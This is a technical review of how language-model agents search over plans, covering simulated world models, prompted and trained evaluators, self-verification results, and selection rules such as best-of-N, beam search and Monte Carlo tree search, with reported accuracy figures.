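Wang and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4, at 59.9% accuracy per step, has less than a 1% chance of getting ten steps right, if the accuracies are multiplied together. But the same formula gives their human testers, at 80%, only an 11% chance, and people can plan ten steps ahead. The formula underestimates the chance of a successful plan because it treats every error as fatal, whereas a plan for washing the dishes can survive a mistake about the colour of a vase. It can also overestimate that chance, because one wrong state can make later predictions worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how each predicted state becomes part of the input for the next one, and concludes that no known remedy removes the problem.

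Li and colleagues had agents carry out whole tasks inside the trained simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They compared the replays' success rate with that of agents that worked in the real environment from the start. If the simulator were faithful, the two rates would be about equal. The ratio of the first to the second averaged 96% in ALFWorld, 91% in SciWorld and 92% in TextWorld. The simulator's exact-match score in TextWorld was only 70.6%, so many of its inexact predictions must have been harmless. In WebShop the ratio was 67%, largely because search results are hard to predict. For one agent, GPT-4o, starting the simulation from real search results raised the ratio from 56% to nearly 100%.

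The simulator also has to be accurate for the actions that a search tries, including the bad ones. Li and colleagues recorded their training data from GPT-4o, and weaker agents often took actions that were rare in that data. In SciWorld, when the simulator was trained on GPT-4o's recordings alone, replays of GPT-4o-mini's actions did only 49% as well as the agent did in reality. Training on the same amount of data from a mix of GPT-4o and several other agents raised this to 81%.

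Picking the best-looking plan adds a further risk, because a bad plan can look good through a prediction error. If 20 bad plans each have an independent 5% chance of looking successful for this reason, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and the search will tend to pick it. Average accuracy per step does not measure this risk. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a small world model, not a language model, whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. On a long task, plans from the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions. Three versions are too few to settle the matter, especially since they also differed in how much of the past they took as input.

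### When a simulated step is worth having

A language model's prediction adds nothing when another tool can easily compute the true next state. A calculator would not have misrecorded the numbers left in the Game of 24. A program can run code instead of having the model guess its output, and, as Hu and Shu (2023) point out in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, chess and Go already have perfect world models. Wang and colleagues describe a middle way, in which a language model writes the simulator as a program. The model has to know the rules, but the computer applies them and keeps track of the state.

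The choice is harder when the true next state is available but slow to reach. A program that controls a web browser can find out what a link does by clicking on it, but to search a tree of clicks it also has to return to earlier states. In a test environment, it can do so by resetting the site and repeating the earlier actions. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with WebDreamer, which simulates each possible click before making any.

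At every page, WebDreamer has GPT-4o suggest several actions and discard the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, GPT-4o writes a short description of what would change on the page. It then rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages several ratings. In one example, the candidates are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box. Clicking "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so WebDreamer makes that click and repeats the process on the real page that loads.

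On 233 tasks in a test environment, an agent that acted without looking ahead succeeded 17.6% of the time, WebDreamer 23.6%, and the search with real clicks 26.2%. Searching with real clicks worked slightly better than imagining the outcomes, but it took much longer. A shopping task took 88 seconds without looking ahead, 179 seconds with WebDreamer and 786 seconds with real search. On live websites, where resetting is impossible, WebDreamer raised success from 26% to 37% on one set of 100 tasks and from 20.2% to 25.0% on another set of 104. The second gain is five tasks, which could be luck.

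To test whether the simulation helped beyond adding a round of scoring, Gu and colleagues removed it and had the model score the candidate actions directly. This did only slightly better than acting without looking ahead and much worse than the full system. GPT-4o produced both the descriptions and the scores, so the simulation added no outside information. It may have helped for the same reason that a chain of thought does, by having the model write out information it already has before scoring.

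WebDreamer did best when it simulated a single step, and its advantage shrank when it simulated two or three. In longer simulations, the model tended to propose convenient next actions that the imagined page did not offer, so every path looked promising and the scores no longer distinguished between them. With one-step simulation, errors do not carry over, because each simulation starts from a real page.

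The case for simulation is strongest when an action cannot be undone. Gu and colleagues mention submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings, all of which a single shopping site may allow. A search that explores by acting on the live site would do these things even on branches it later abandons. *Qwen-AgentWorld* lists irreversible operations, private systems and systems with no public version as reasons to simulate existing environments.

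Li and colleagues tested the idea on WebShop, where checking out ends the task whether or not the agent has chosen the right product. Before checking out, the agent tries the step in the trained simulator and goes ahead only if the simulator predicts success. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%. Stronger agents gained less: GPT-5 went from 51.0% to 53.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61.0% to 62.0%. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo's rate fell back to 25.6%. Li and colleagues attribute this to repeated checks changing the agent's context and behaviour, which leads it into situations that the simulator predicts less well.

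## The language model as evaluator

A predicted state helps a search only once something has scored it. Most scaffolds score it with another prompt to a language model. The model outputs text and probabilities, so the programmer also needs a rule that converts these into a numerical score.

### From text to a number

The table lists the common rules. Here *k* is the number of times the program runs the prompt.

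| Score | What the program does | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal class | has the model rate one state as sure, likely or impossible, *k* times | *w*(*v*₁) + … + *w*(*v*ₖ), where *w* gives the points for each verdict |
| Grade | has the model grade one text from 1 to 10, *k* times | (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₖ) / *k* |
| Probability of "Yes" | prompts the model with a question about whether a step is correct | the probability of "Yes" as the next token |
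| Agreement | has the model answer the same question *k* times | *n* / *k*, where *n* samples share the most common answer |
| Vote | lists all the candidates and has the model pick the best, *k* times | the number of votes for each candidate |
| Trained scorer | runs a separate model trained to rate steps | a learned function of the problem and the steps so far |

Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al.) used verbal classes for the Game of 24 and votes for creative writing, where the prompt asks GPT-4 to analyse five plans and then name the most promising one. A pairwise comparison is a vote between two candidates. A vote always produces a winner, even when all five plans are bad, whereas grades can be low for all of them. GPT-4's grades were fairly stable, with a standard deviation of about 0.56 when it graded the same passage five times, but a stable grade can still be wrong.

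Hao and colleagues ask the model "Is this reasoning step correct?" and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Chen and colleagues use a longer prompt to evaluate database queries. It shows a worked example from a similar question, then the new question and the candidate query, and asks whether the query is correct given the question. OpenAI's interface showed only the five most likely tokens, so when "Yes" was missing and "No" appeared with probability *p*, the program used 1 − *p* as the probability of "Yes". A single call gives a finely graded score, but the model cannot reason before it answers.

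Agreement measures how consistent a model's answers are, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score. Hao and colleagues found that RAP's other score, the probability of an action, was usually informative a few steps from the goal but less reliable further away.

Trained scorers are either process reward models, which score each step, or outcome reward models, which score a finished answer (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*). Both need labelled examples, while prompted scoring does not.

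### How often the right answer gets the higher score

Chen and colleagues measure an evaluator by its pairwise accuracy. They take a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, score both, and count how often the correct one comes out ahead:

accuracy = (pairs where score(correct) > score(wrong)) / (all pairs).

Random scores would get 50%. CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for code, wrote the candidate programs. Some were Python solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and others were database queries in SQL for the Spider and Bird question collections.

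| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 54.0% | 44.6% | 48.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B, trained to judge | 62.4% | 52.4% | – |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained to judge | 69.7% | 62.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

The small models often did no better than chance, and even GPT-4 Turbo ranked about a quarter of the query pairs in the wrong order. These 2024 results are for models from 2023, and the evaluators had to answer in a single token.

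Some of the errors came from missing information. Chen and colleagues examined 50 pairs from Bird that CodeLlama-13B had ranked wrongly, and in half of them the query it preferred would not run. They then ran each query, scored any that failed as zero, and showed the evaluator the first five rows of the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 89.2% on Bird and from 67.0% to 90.0% on Spider. In mathematics the same change added only about four points, presumably because a wrong program usually still runs and prints a plausible number.

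An evaluator can also rank candidates tolerably but be poor at judging whether any one of them is correct. When GPT-4 Turbo's scores on Spider were converted to yes-or-no verdicts, they reached a macro F1 of only 54.9 out of 100, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct queries and wrong ones. This weakness matters more for a search that stops when the evaluator approves an answer than for one that only sorts its candidates.

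### Whether larger models judge better

In the Game of 24, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 hurt Tree of Thoughts' performance far more when GPT-3.5 proposed the steps than when it judged them. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this pattern with open models of different sizes. It also used Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which each character always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from their statements.

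| Proposer | Evaluator | Game of 24 | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8B | 1.3% | 20.5% |
| 8B | 70B | 1.9% | 21.3% |
| 70B | 8B | 33.4% | 52.0% |
| 70B | 70B | 33.8% | 52.0% |

In the Game of 24, a larger proposer multiplied the success rate by 26, while a larger evaluator made almost no difference unless the original evaluator was too small. With a 2-billion-parameter evaluator, the 70B proposer solved 10.8% of the puzzles, about the same as with plain chain of thought (10.4%).

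A better evaluator would have helped in these puzzles. In another experiment, the team replaced the evaluator with a program that knew the right answers and made errors at a chosen rate, and the search solved more puzzles as the error rate fell. But the 70B model was not much better at judging than the 8B model. The gap may be wider for harder judgements, since small models did much worse than large ones on whole programs.

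The pattern has partly held up in newer models. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares four open models with two leading commercial ones at checking competition-level proofs. The smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. Every model's accuracy also depended on the prompt. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the smaller models had the mathematical ability but general judging prompts did not reliably elicit it.

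### Models that check their own answers

A language model can act as an evaluator by reviewing its own answer and trying again if it finds a mistake. Several papers from around 2023 reported that this worked well. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested it with GPT-4 on tasks where a short program can check any answer with certainty. One was graph colouring, in which the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. They also used Blocksworld and a disguised version with the same rules but unrelated words for the actions.

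GPT-4 wrote an answer, and a second prompt asked it to judge and criticise that answer. If it found fault, a third prompt gave it all the earlier attempts and criticisms and asked for a new answer, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a program checked the answer and reported either only that it was wrong or also what the first error was. In the last version, GPT-4 got no feedback and answered the same question up to 25 times, until the program accepted an answer.

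| Task (100 problems each) | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program reports right or wrong | Program names first error | Up to 25 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 72% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 14% |

Self-checking lowered the score in three of the four tasks, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans in disguised Blocksworld, so self-checking usually replaced a good first answer with a worse one. GPT-4 judged colourings with 72% accuracy, but most of the colourings were wrong, and rejecting all of them would have scored 76%. In the Game of 24, it rejected 21% of correct expressions and accepted 10% of wrong ones. Its written criticisms were also unreliable,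 and in graph colouring they often cited connections that did not exist.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that such loops help mostly by combining many guesses with a reliable checker, because detailed feedback usually did no better than asking again. Blocksworld is an exception that deserves more weight than they give it. Naming the first illegal move raised the score there from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 fresh answers. Blocksworld is also the only task where self-checking helped, and the only one where GPT-4 was already fairly good without help.

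The same model was a more useful evaluator in Tree of Thoughts, where its judgments of states in the Game of 24 helped raise the score from 4% to 74%. Tree of Thoughts adds up three verdicts per state and keeps five states, so one wrong rejection seldom does much harm, whereas in the self-checking loop it discards a correct answer. The worked examples in the Tree of Thoughts prompt probably help too.

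Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found the same decline on question-answering tasks. They had the model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again with the review in its context. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single round. Rewording the review prompt changed the size of the losses but never produced a gain.

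GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its GSM8K answers when prompted to review them. When it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues suggest that the review prompt makes the model more likely to change its answer, particularly on multiple-choice questions, where the wrong options also look relevant.

Huang and colleagues also explain why earlier papers reported gains from revision. Some used the true answer to decide when to stop revising, which protects every answer that is already right. Under this setup, GPT-4 went from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 from 75.9% to 84.3%. The revision baseline in Tree of Thoughts also used the true answer this way. Another paper began with a vague prompt and put the full requirements only in the feedback. When Huang and colleagues moved the requirements into the first prompt, the model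 scored 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after. With nine answers per problem on GSM8K, debate among several copies of a model reached 83.0%, while a plain majority vote reached 88.2%.

### Judging after reasoning training

All the models in those two papers date from 2023, before developers trained models to write long chains of thought. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine tasks, with many of them judging one another's answers. They measured what an evaluator adds to the simplest possible search, which samples answers until the evaluator accepts one. Let *a* be the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, *T* the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts, and *F* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the search can run for as long as it needs, its accuracy equals the share of accepted answers that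 are correct, so the improvement is

gain = *aT* / (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*) − *a*.

Suppose that half the answers are correct, and that the evaluator accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 75% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 25 percentage points. If the evaluator instead accepts 90% of both, only half the accepted answers are correct, so there is no gain. In trials with up to ten attempts per problem, the measured improvements closely matched this calculation.

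Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging those of unrelated models. Self-checking added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reasoning models in the test. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check themselves while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This explanation fits the result, though the phrase counts don't show that the checks improve the answers.

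Self-checking is unreliable partly because of a bias towards familiar reasoning. Lu and colleagues found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. Reasoning training made Qwen models better judges of other models but more likely to accept their own mistakes. An evaluator from a different model family is therefore often the better choice, if it is reasonably strong.

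Judges also respond to features unrelated to correctness. When Chen, White and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B repair its own Python programs, it often copied the program and added explanations in English. The added text shared words with the problem, which raised the evaluator's score even though the result no longer ran. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39.4% without revision to 10.2%. Judges that compare texts side by side also tend to favour the longer text and the one that comes first, and both biases can affect a vote among five listed plans. Repeating the vote with the plans in a different order reveals the effect of position, but there is no equally simple way to remove the effect of length.

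By 2026 the strongest models could find real errors in advanced mathematics, but not reliably. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians mark 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems. The team kept proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so these were hard cases. The table gives the results from July 2026. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the model's explanation agrees with the experts' account of what is wrong.

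| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was too lenient and accepted nearly every proof, whereas GPT-5.5 was too strict and rejected a fifth of the valid ones, almost always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as an error. By Lu and colleagues' formula, if half of a proposer's proofs were valid, filtering with GPT-5.5 would raise the valid share to about 75%, and filtering with Claude Opus 4.8 would raise it to about 61%.

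Kong and colleagues did better with a judge they trained from a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert markings. It judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable. On 94 proofs held out of training, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the flawed ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5. Part of this advantage comes from the eight-verdict rule, which raised rejection of flawed proofs from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered acceptance of valid ones by only two percentage points. Repeated verdicts can therefore be useful even from a single model.

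A judge's accuracy also depends on how the prompt divides the work. *Hard2Verify*, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well models check individual steps in difficult mathematics, and GPT-5 was the strongest commercial model on it. A judge can name the first wrong step directly, or it can label every step and let a program pick out the first one labelled wrong. Strong models located errors better when they labelled every step, probably because this makes them examine each one more closely, but it could make weaker models less accurate.

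### When checking is easier than solving

Hao and colleagues justify self-evaluation by arguing that recognising an error is sometimes easier than avoiding it. Researchers call this verification asymmetry, and *Variation in Verification* (2025) uses the term in studying how problem difficulty and model strength affect judging. In the standard example, from complexity theory, solving a large Sudoku can take an enormous amount of trial and error, but checking a completed grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes.

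Lu and colleagues found that evaluators helped most on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Gains were larger on Sudoku, logical constraint problems, and school and competition mathematics than on matrix multiplication, where the obvious check is to do the multiplication again. Gains were also small on science, social science and common-sense questions, because a judge needs much the same knowledge as a solver to tell whether an answer is right.

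*The Future of Facts* (2026) treats facts as a case where checking is easier than answering. People recognise a name on a list more readily than they recall it, and something similar holds for language models. A model can give a verdict by choosing between a few tokens, but it has to produce an answer correctly token by token. This may be compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding, because their factual tests were mostly multiple-choice, so the solver was already picking from a list and had no recall problem for a judge to fix. In a search, a model can therefore usefully judge facts that its proposer leaves out or misremembers, but not facts that neither has learned.

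*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to separate every correct answer from every wrong one while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by at most a constant factor, so a chance near zero can stay near zero. The paper's example task is finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. A model with about a billion parameters learned to judge proposed routes with at least 98% accuracy on new examples.

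Stechly and colleagues object that the complexity argument has little bearing on language models, because it concerns the number of steps a correct procedure needs and a language model may not be following one. Their graph-colouring result supports this objection. GPT-4 rejected 96% of the correct colourings, although a program can check a colouring with a single loop over the connections. Reasoning models with room to write out each check do better on such problems, but language models can still make mistakes on checks that are trivial for a program.

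Skill at solving problems does not guarantee skill at judging solutions. Kong and colleagues tested models on both, using 31 problems at the level of doctoral exams. Models that were better at writing proofs also tended to reject flawed proofs more often (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), but proof-writing success was only weakly related to a balanced score that also counted valid proofs accepted (0.21). GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs, yet two thirds of the flawed proofs it accepted contained a reasoning error.

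Most of this evidence concerns finished answers, but a tree search mainly has to score unfinished ones, which can be harder. A judge can check a finished colouring just by looking at the connections, but deciding whether a half-finished one can still be completed is another colouring problem, with no known fast general method. The evaluators in Tree of Thoughts faced this harder task, which was manageable in the Game of 24 because so few numbers are left to combine.

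## Selection rules and how accurate the evaluator must be

The harm from an evaluator's errors depends on the selection rule. Some rules use the scores once, to choose among finished answers. Others use them at every step to discard low-scoring candidates, so a single wrong score can eliminate a promising candidate.

### Best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

In *best-of-N*, the program samples *N* complete answers independently, has the evaluator score each one, and returns the one with the highest score. The evaluator therefore never has to score partial answers.

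*Beam search* keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions (the beam) after each step and permanently discards the rest. Tree of Thoughts used it on the Game of 24. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-N as a one-step beam search in which the step is a whole answer.

*Monte Carlo tree search*, which RAP uses, can return to a branch it has neglected. It builds its tree by repeating four phases until the budget runs out.

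1. Selection: starting at the root, the program moves from each state to one of its children until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: the proposer suggests next steps from there, and the program adds them to the tree.
3. Simulation: the proposer continues from a new step to a finished answer without branching, and the evaluator scores that answer.
4. Back-propagation: the program returns along the path to the root, adding one visit to each state and updating its average score.

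The selection phase has to balance steps that have scored well against steps it has hardly tried. The standard formula is UCT (upper confidence bound for trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006. The program moves to the child with the highest value of

UCT = *v* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *v* is the child's average score, *n* is the number of visits to the child, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and *c* is a weight that the programmer sets. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the child gets more visits. For a parent with 10 visits and a weight of 1:

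| Step | Average score | Visits | Bonus | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.42 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.67 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.17 |

The program explores B, although A has the better average. If the simulation from B scores 0, B's average falls to 0.4 and its UCT to 1.29, so the next visit goes to A, which now has 1.43. If it scores 1, B's average rises to 0.73 and B stays ahead. With the weight *c* below about 0.44, the program would have chosen A instead of B at the start.

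### The accuracy threshold

Chen and colleagues tested how accurate an evaluator has to be before a tree search is worth running. To control the accuracy, they replaced the evaluator with a program that knew the right answers and computed a score *s* between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The program returned *s* with a chosen probability and the inverted score, 1 − *s*, the rest of the time. If *s* is always 0 or 1 and ties are broken at random, the probability of returning *s* equals the pairwise accuracy.

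Chen and colleagues compared three rules for selecting programs written by CodeLlama-13B. Re-ranking, or best-of-N, samples N programs and keeps the highest-scoring one. Iterative correction has the model revise its best program for up to ten rounds. The tree search repeatedly takes the highest-scoring partial program, adds a line of Python or a clause of SQL, has the model complete the program, and scores the completed version.

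When the evaluator's accuracy was 0.8 or lower, tree search did worse than the other two rules on all three question sets. Its results improved sharply at 0.9, where it began to beat them. Re-ranking improved steadily with accuracy. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because of the simulations. Scoring partial programs directly could have saved time, but the models struggled to do that in Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests.

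To see why the threshold is so high, suppose a search chooses among five candidates at each step, only one of which is right, and the right one beats each of the other four independently with the same probability.

| Chance of beating each rival | Ranks first among five | Ranks first three steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 7% |
| 90% | 66% | 28% |
| 95% | 81% | 54% |
| 99% | 96% | 89% |

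An evaluator that ranks nine pairs in ten correctly would therefore guide a three-step search correctly about a quarter of the time. Best-of-N needs a correct ranking only once. The table somewhat underestimates success, because all four comparisons involve the right candidate's score and so tend to succeed or fail together. If the evaluator inverts one score in ten, as in the experiment, and ties break at random, the right candidate ranks first 75% of the time. Many problems also have more than one good next step, and a wider beam can keep a good candidate that ranks second.

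Even with a perfect evaluator, tree search did only modestly better than re-ranking. On the Spider database questions, re-ranking reached 71.0% and tree search 76.2%. On the harder Bird questions, re-ranking reached 27.0% and tree search 29.3%, while iterative correction beat both at 32.7%. Tree search sometimes went wrong on Bird because every early step scored 0, so it had no basis for choosing among them.

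With real language models as evaluators, most of which fall short of 0.9 accuracy, tree search never beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin. The strongest evaluator for database queries was a CodeLlama-13B that Chen and colleagues trained to judge queries and their results. With it, tree search scored 67.5% on Spider and re-ranking scored 70.3%. On Bird, tree search took 266 seconds per question and re-ranking took 16. Across the three question sets, re-ranking got 61 questions right that tree search got wrong. In 35 of them, the evaluator ranked a wrong program above a correct one, and in the other 26, the search stopped before it found a correct program.

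The 0.9 figure comes from one small proposer and from errors that were random by design. Real evaluators make systematic errors, so their threshold may differ. But in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) got a similar result with an evaluator trained to score reasoning steps. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

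| Selection rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 72.7% |
| Beam search, four states kept | 71.9% |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Always extend the highest-scoring state | 46.0% |

The tree searches generated considerably more text than best-of-8 but were no more accurate. At least one of the eight answers was right on 79.8% of problems, so the evaluator's mistakes lowered accuracy by about seven points even when it only had to choose among finished answers. The evaluator's scores were also less informative early in a solution. They had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer near the end, but 0.37 ten steps before it. This helps explain why the rule that always extends the highest-scoring state did so badly, while Monte Carlo tree search, which in this version used only the scores of finished answers, came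 close to best-of-8.

### When a larger budget lowers accuracy

Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that a search can do worse when given more computation. They trained Llama-2 7B on GSM8K and on the Game of 24, and trained an evaluator to predict from a partial solution whether the answer would be right. Their baseline was the version of Monte Carlo tree search from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. It scores each new state directly instead of running a simulation, and gives a larger exploration bonus to steps with a higher probability under the proposer.

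| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero rule | GSM8K, repaired rule | Game of 24, AlphaZero rule | Game of 24, repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 2,000 tokens) | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large (up to 18,000 tokens on GSM8K, 6,000 on the Game of 24) | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

The AlphaZero rule scored lower on GSM8K with the largest budget than with the smallest, and about the same as best-of-32 (53.4%). Its drop on the Game of 24 was only 1.4 points, about the size of the variation between settings, so the evidence for a decline is stronger on GSM8K.

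Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees that led to wrong answers and found that most visits had gone to a few steps. The AlphaZero rule picks the final step by visit count, so a larger search budget mostly reinforced an early preference.

They fixed this with *sequential halving*, which divides the budget into equal rounds and eliminates half of the candidates after each. With 8 candidate steps and 24 simulations, there are three rounds of 8 simulations. Each candidate gets one simulation in the first round, the best four get two each in the second, the best two get four each in the third, and the winner becomes the next step. Every candidate in a round gets the same number of simulations, so one with a lucky early score cannot take up most of the budget. The repaired rule also chooses its initial candidates with some randomness. In a separate GSM8K test, removing sequential halving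 lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the randomness lowered it by 1.7. The original and repaired rules used the same evaluator, so at least part of the original decline came from how the search allocated its simulations.

Other searches have the same problem. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) reports that a larger search raised accuracy by only 0.5%, even though tree search already used several times as many tokens as a single answer. Many branches were duplicates, such as "3+4=7" and "4+3=7", and the evaluator's scores were too unstable to guide the search out of a bad region. Reasoning models have this problem too. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy fell steadily as beams widened for one group of models, which may include DeepSeek-R1, and levelled off or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

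Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared independent sampling with beam search guided by a step scorer, counting a problem as solved if any finished answer was right. With one finished answer, beam search's solve rate on GSM8K was over 20 percentage points higher than sampling's. With 16 answers it was lower, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on competition mathematics. In a related set of runs, 77–89% of the failures happened because the search discarded a partial solution that could still have succeeded.

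This measure favours independent sampling, because in practice the right answer still has to be picked out of the 32. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compares beam search with best-of-N where the evaluator must pick the answer. Beam search got worse with larger budgets on easy questions but consistently beat best-of-N on harder ones. A plausible reason is that most samples on easy questions are already right, so search has little to gain and can still steer towards a wrong answer, whereas on hard questions unguided sampling may not produce a right answer at all.

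### Why searching harder finds the evaluator's mistakes

Sequential halving does not make the evaluator any more accurate, and a larger search also has more chances to find candidates that the evaluator overrates. The simplest version of this effect is known as the winner's curse. Suppose that each score is the candidate's true quality plus random noise. The top scorer among many is then likely to be good, and also likely to have been lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the case where both quality and noise follow a bell curve. If a candidate's score is above average by some amount, the expected part of that lead that is real is

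Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

When the evaluator's noise and the candidates' true values have equal variance, on average half of the top candidate's lead in score is real. More search still helps, but less than the scores suggest, so this kind of noise cannot explain why accuracy falls as search increases.

For accuracy to fall as the number of samples grows, the evaluator needs a worse flaw, such as scoring a few rare wrong answers above the right ones. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are right and that the evaluator ranks them above all the wrong ones, except that one answer in a thousand is a wrong one that it ranks highest of all. Best-of-N is then right 30% of the time with one sample, 96% with 10, 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. This evaluator is almost perfect on individual answers, but a large enough sample nearly always contains one of the wrong answers it ranks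 highest, and best-of-N then picks that answer.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, reports that accuracy rose as the number of solutions the evaluator chose among increased to 400, then began to fall. The paper attributes the fall to wrong solutions that the evaluator scored highly. It also found that, with 100 solutions, a majority vote among the top three to five was more accurate than taking the top-ranked one.

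Gao and colleagues measured the effect systematically. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model, a network trained to score text by human preference, in place of people. Its verdicts on pairs of answers served as training data for smaller evaluators of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they selected answers with a small evaluator and checked their quality with the large one. Quality first rose with the number of samples *n* and later fell, following the formula

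quality gain = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

Here *d* measures how far selection moves the answers away from what the model would normally write, and α and β depend on the evaluator. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The decline is slow because *d* grows slowly with *n*. If quality peaked at 32 samples, the gain would disappear only at about 60,000. Larger evaluators and more training data raised the peak. Evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger proposer gained less from selection, but it did not over-optimize more.

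Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the evaluator's training data. They prove, in a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of training comparisons and *K* is *d*², the amount of selection. Selecting harder helps only while *K* is below about ln *M*, so the number of samples worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the training data. The gain grows very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln *M*) by only 40%. Their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 8,192 samples per question, fit this formula closely, although ln *M* without the square root fits almost as well for the smallest evaluator.

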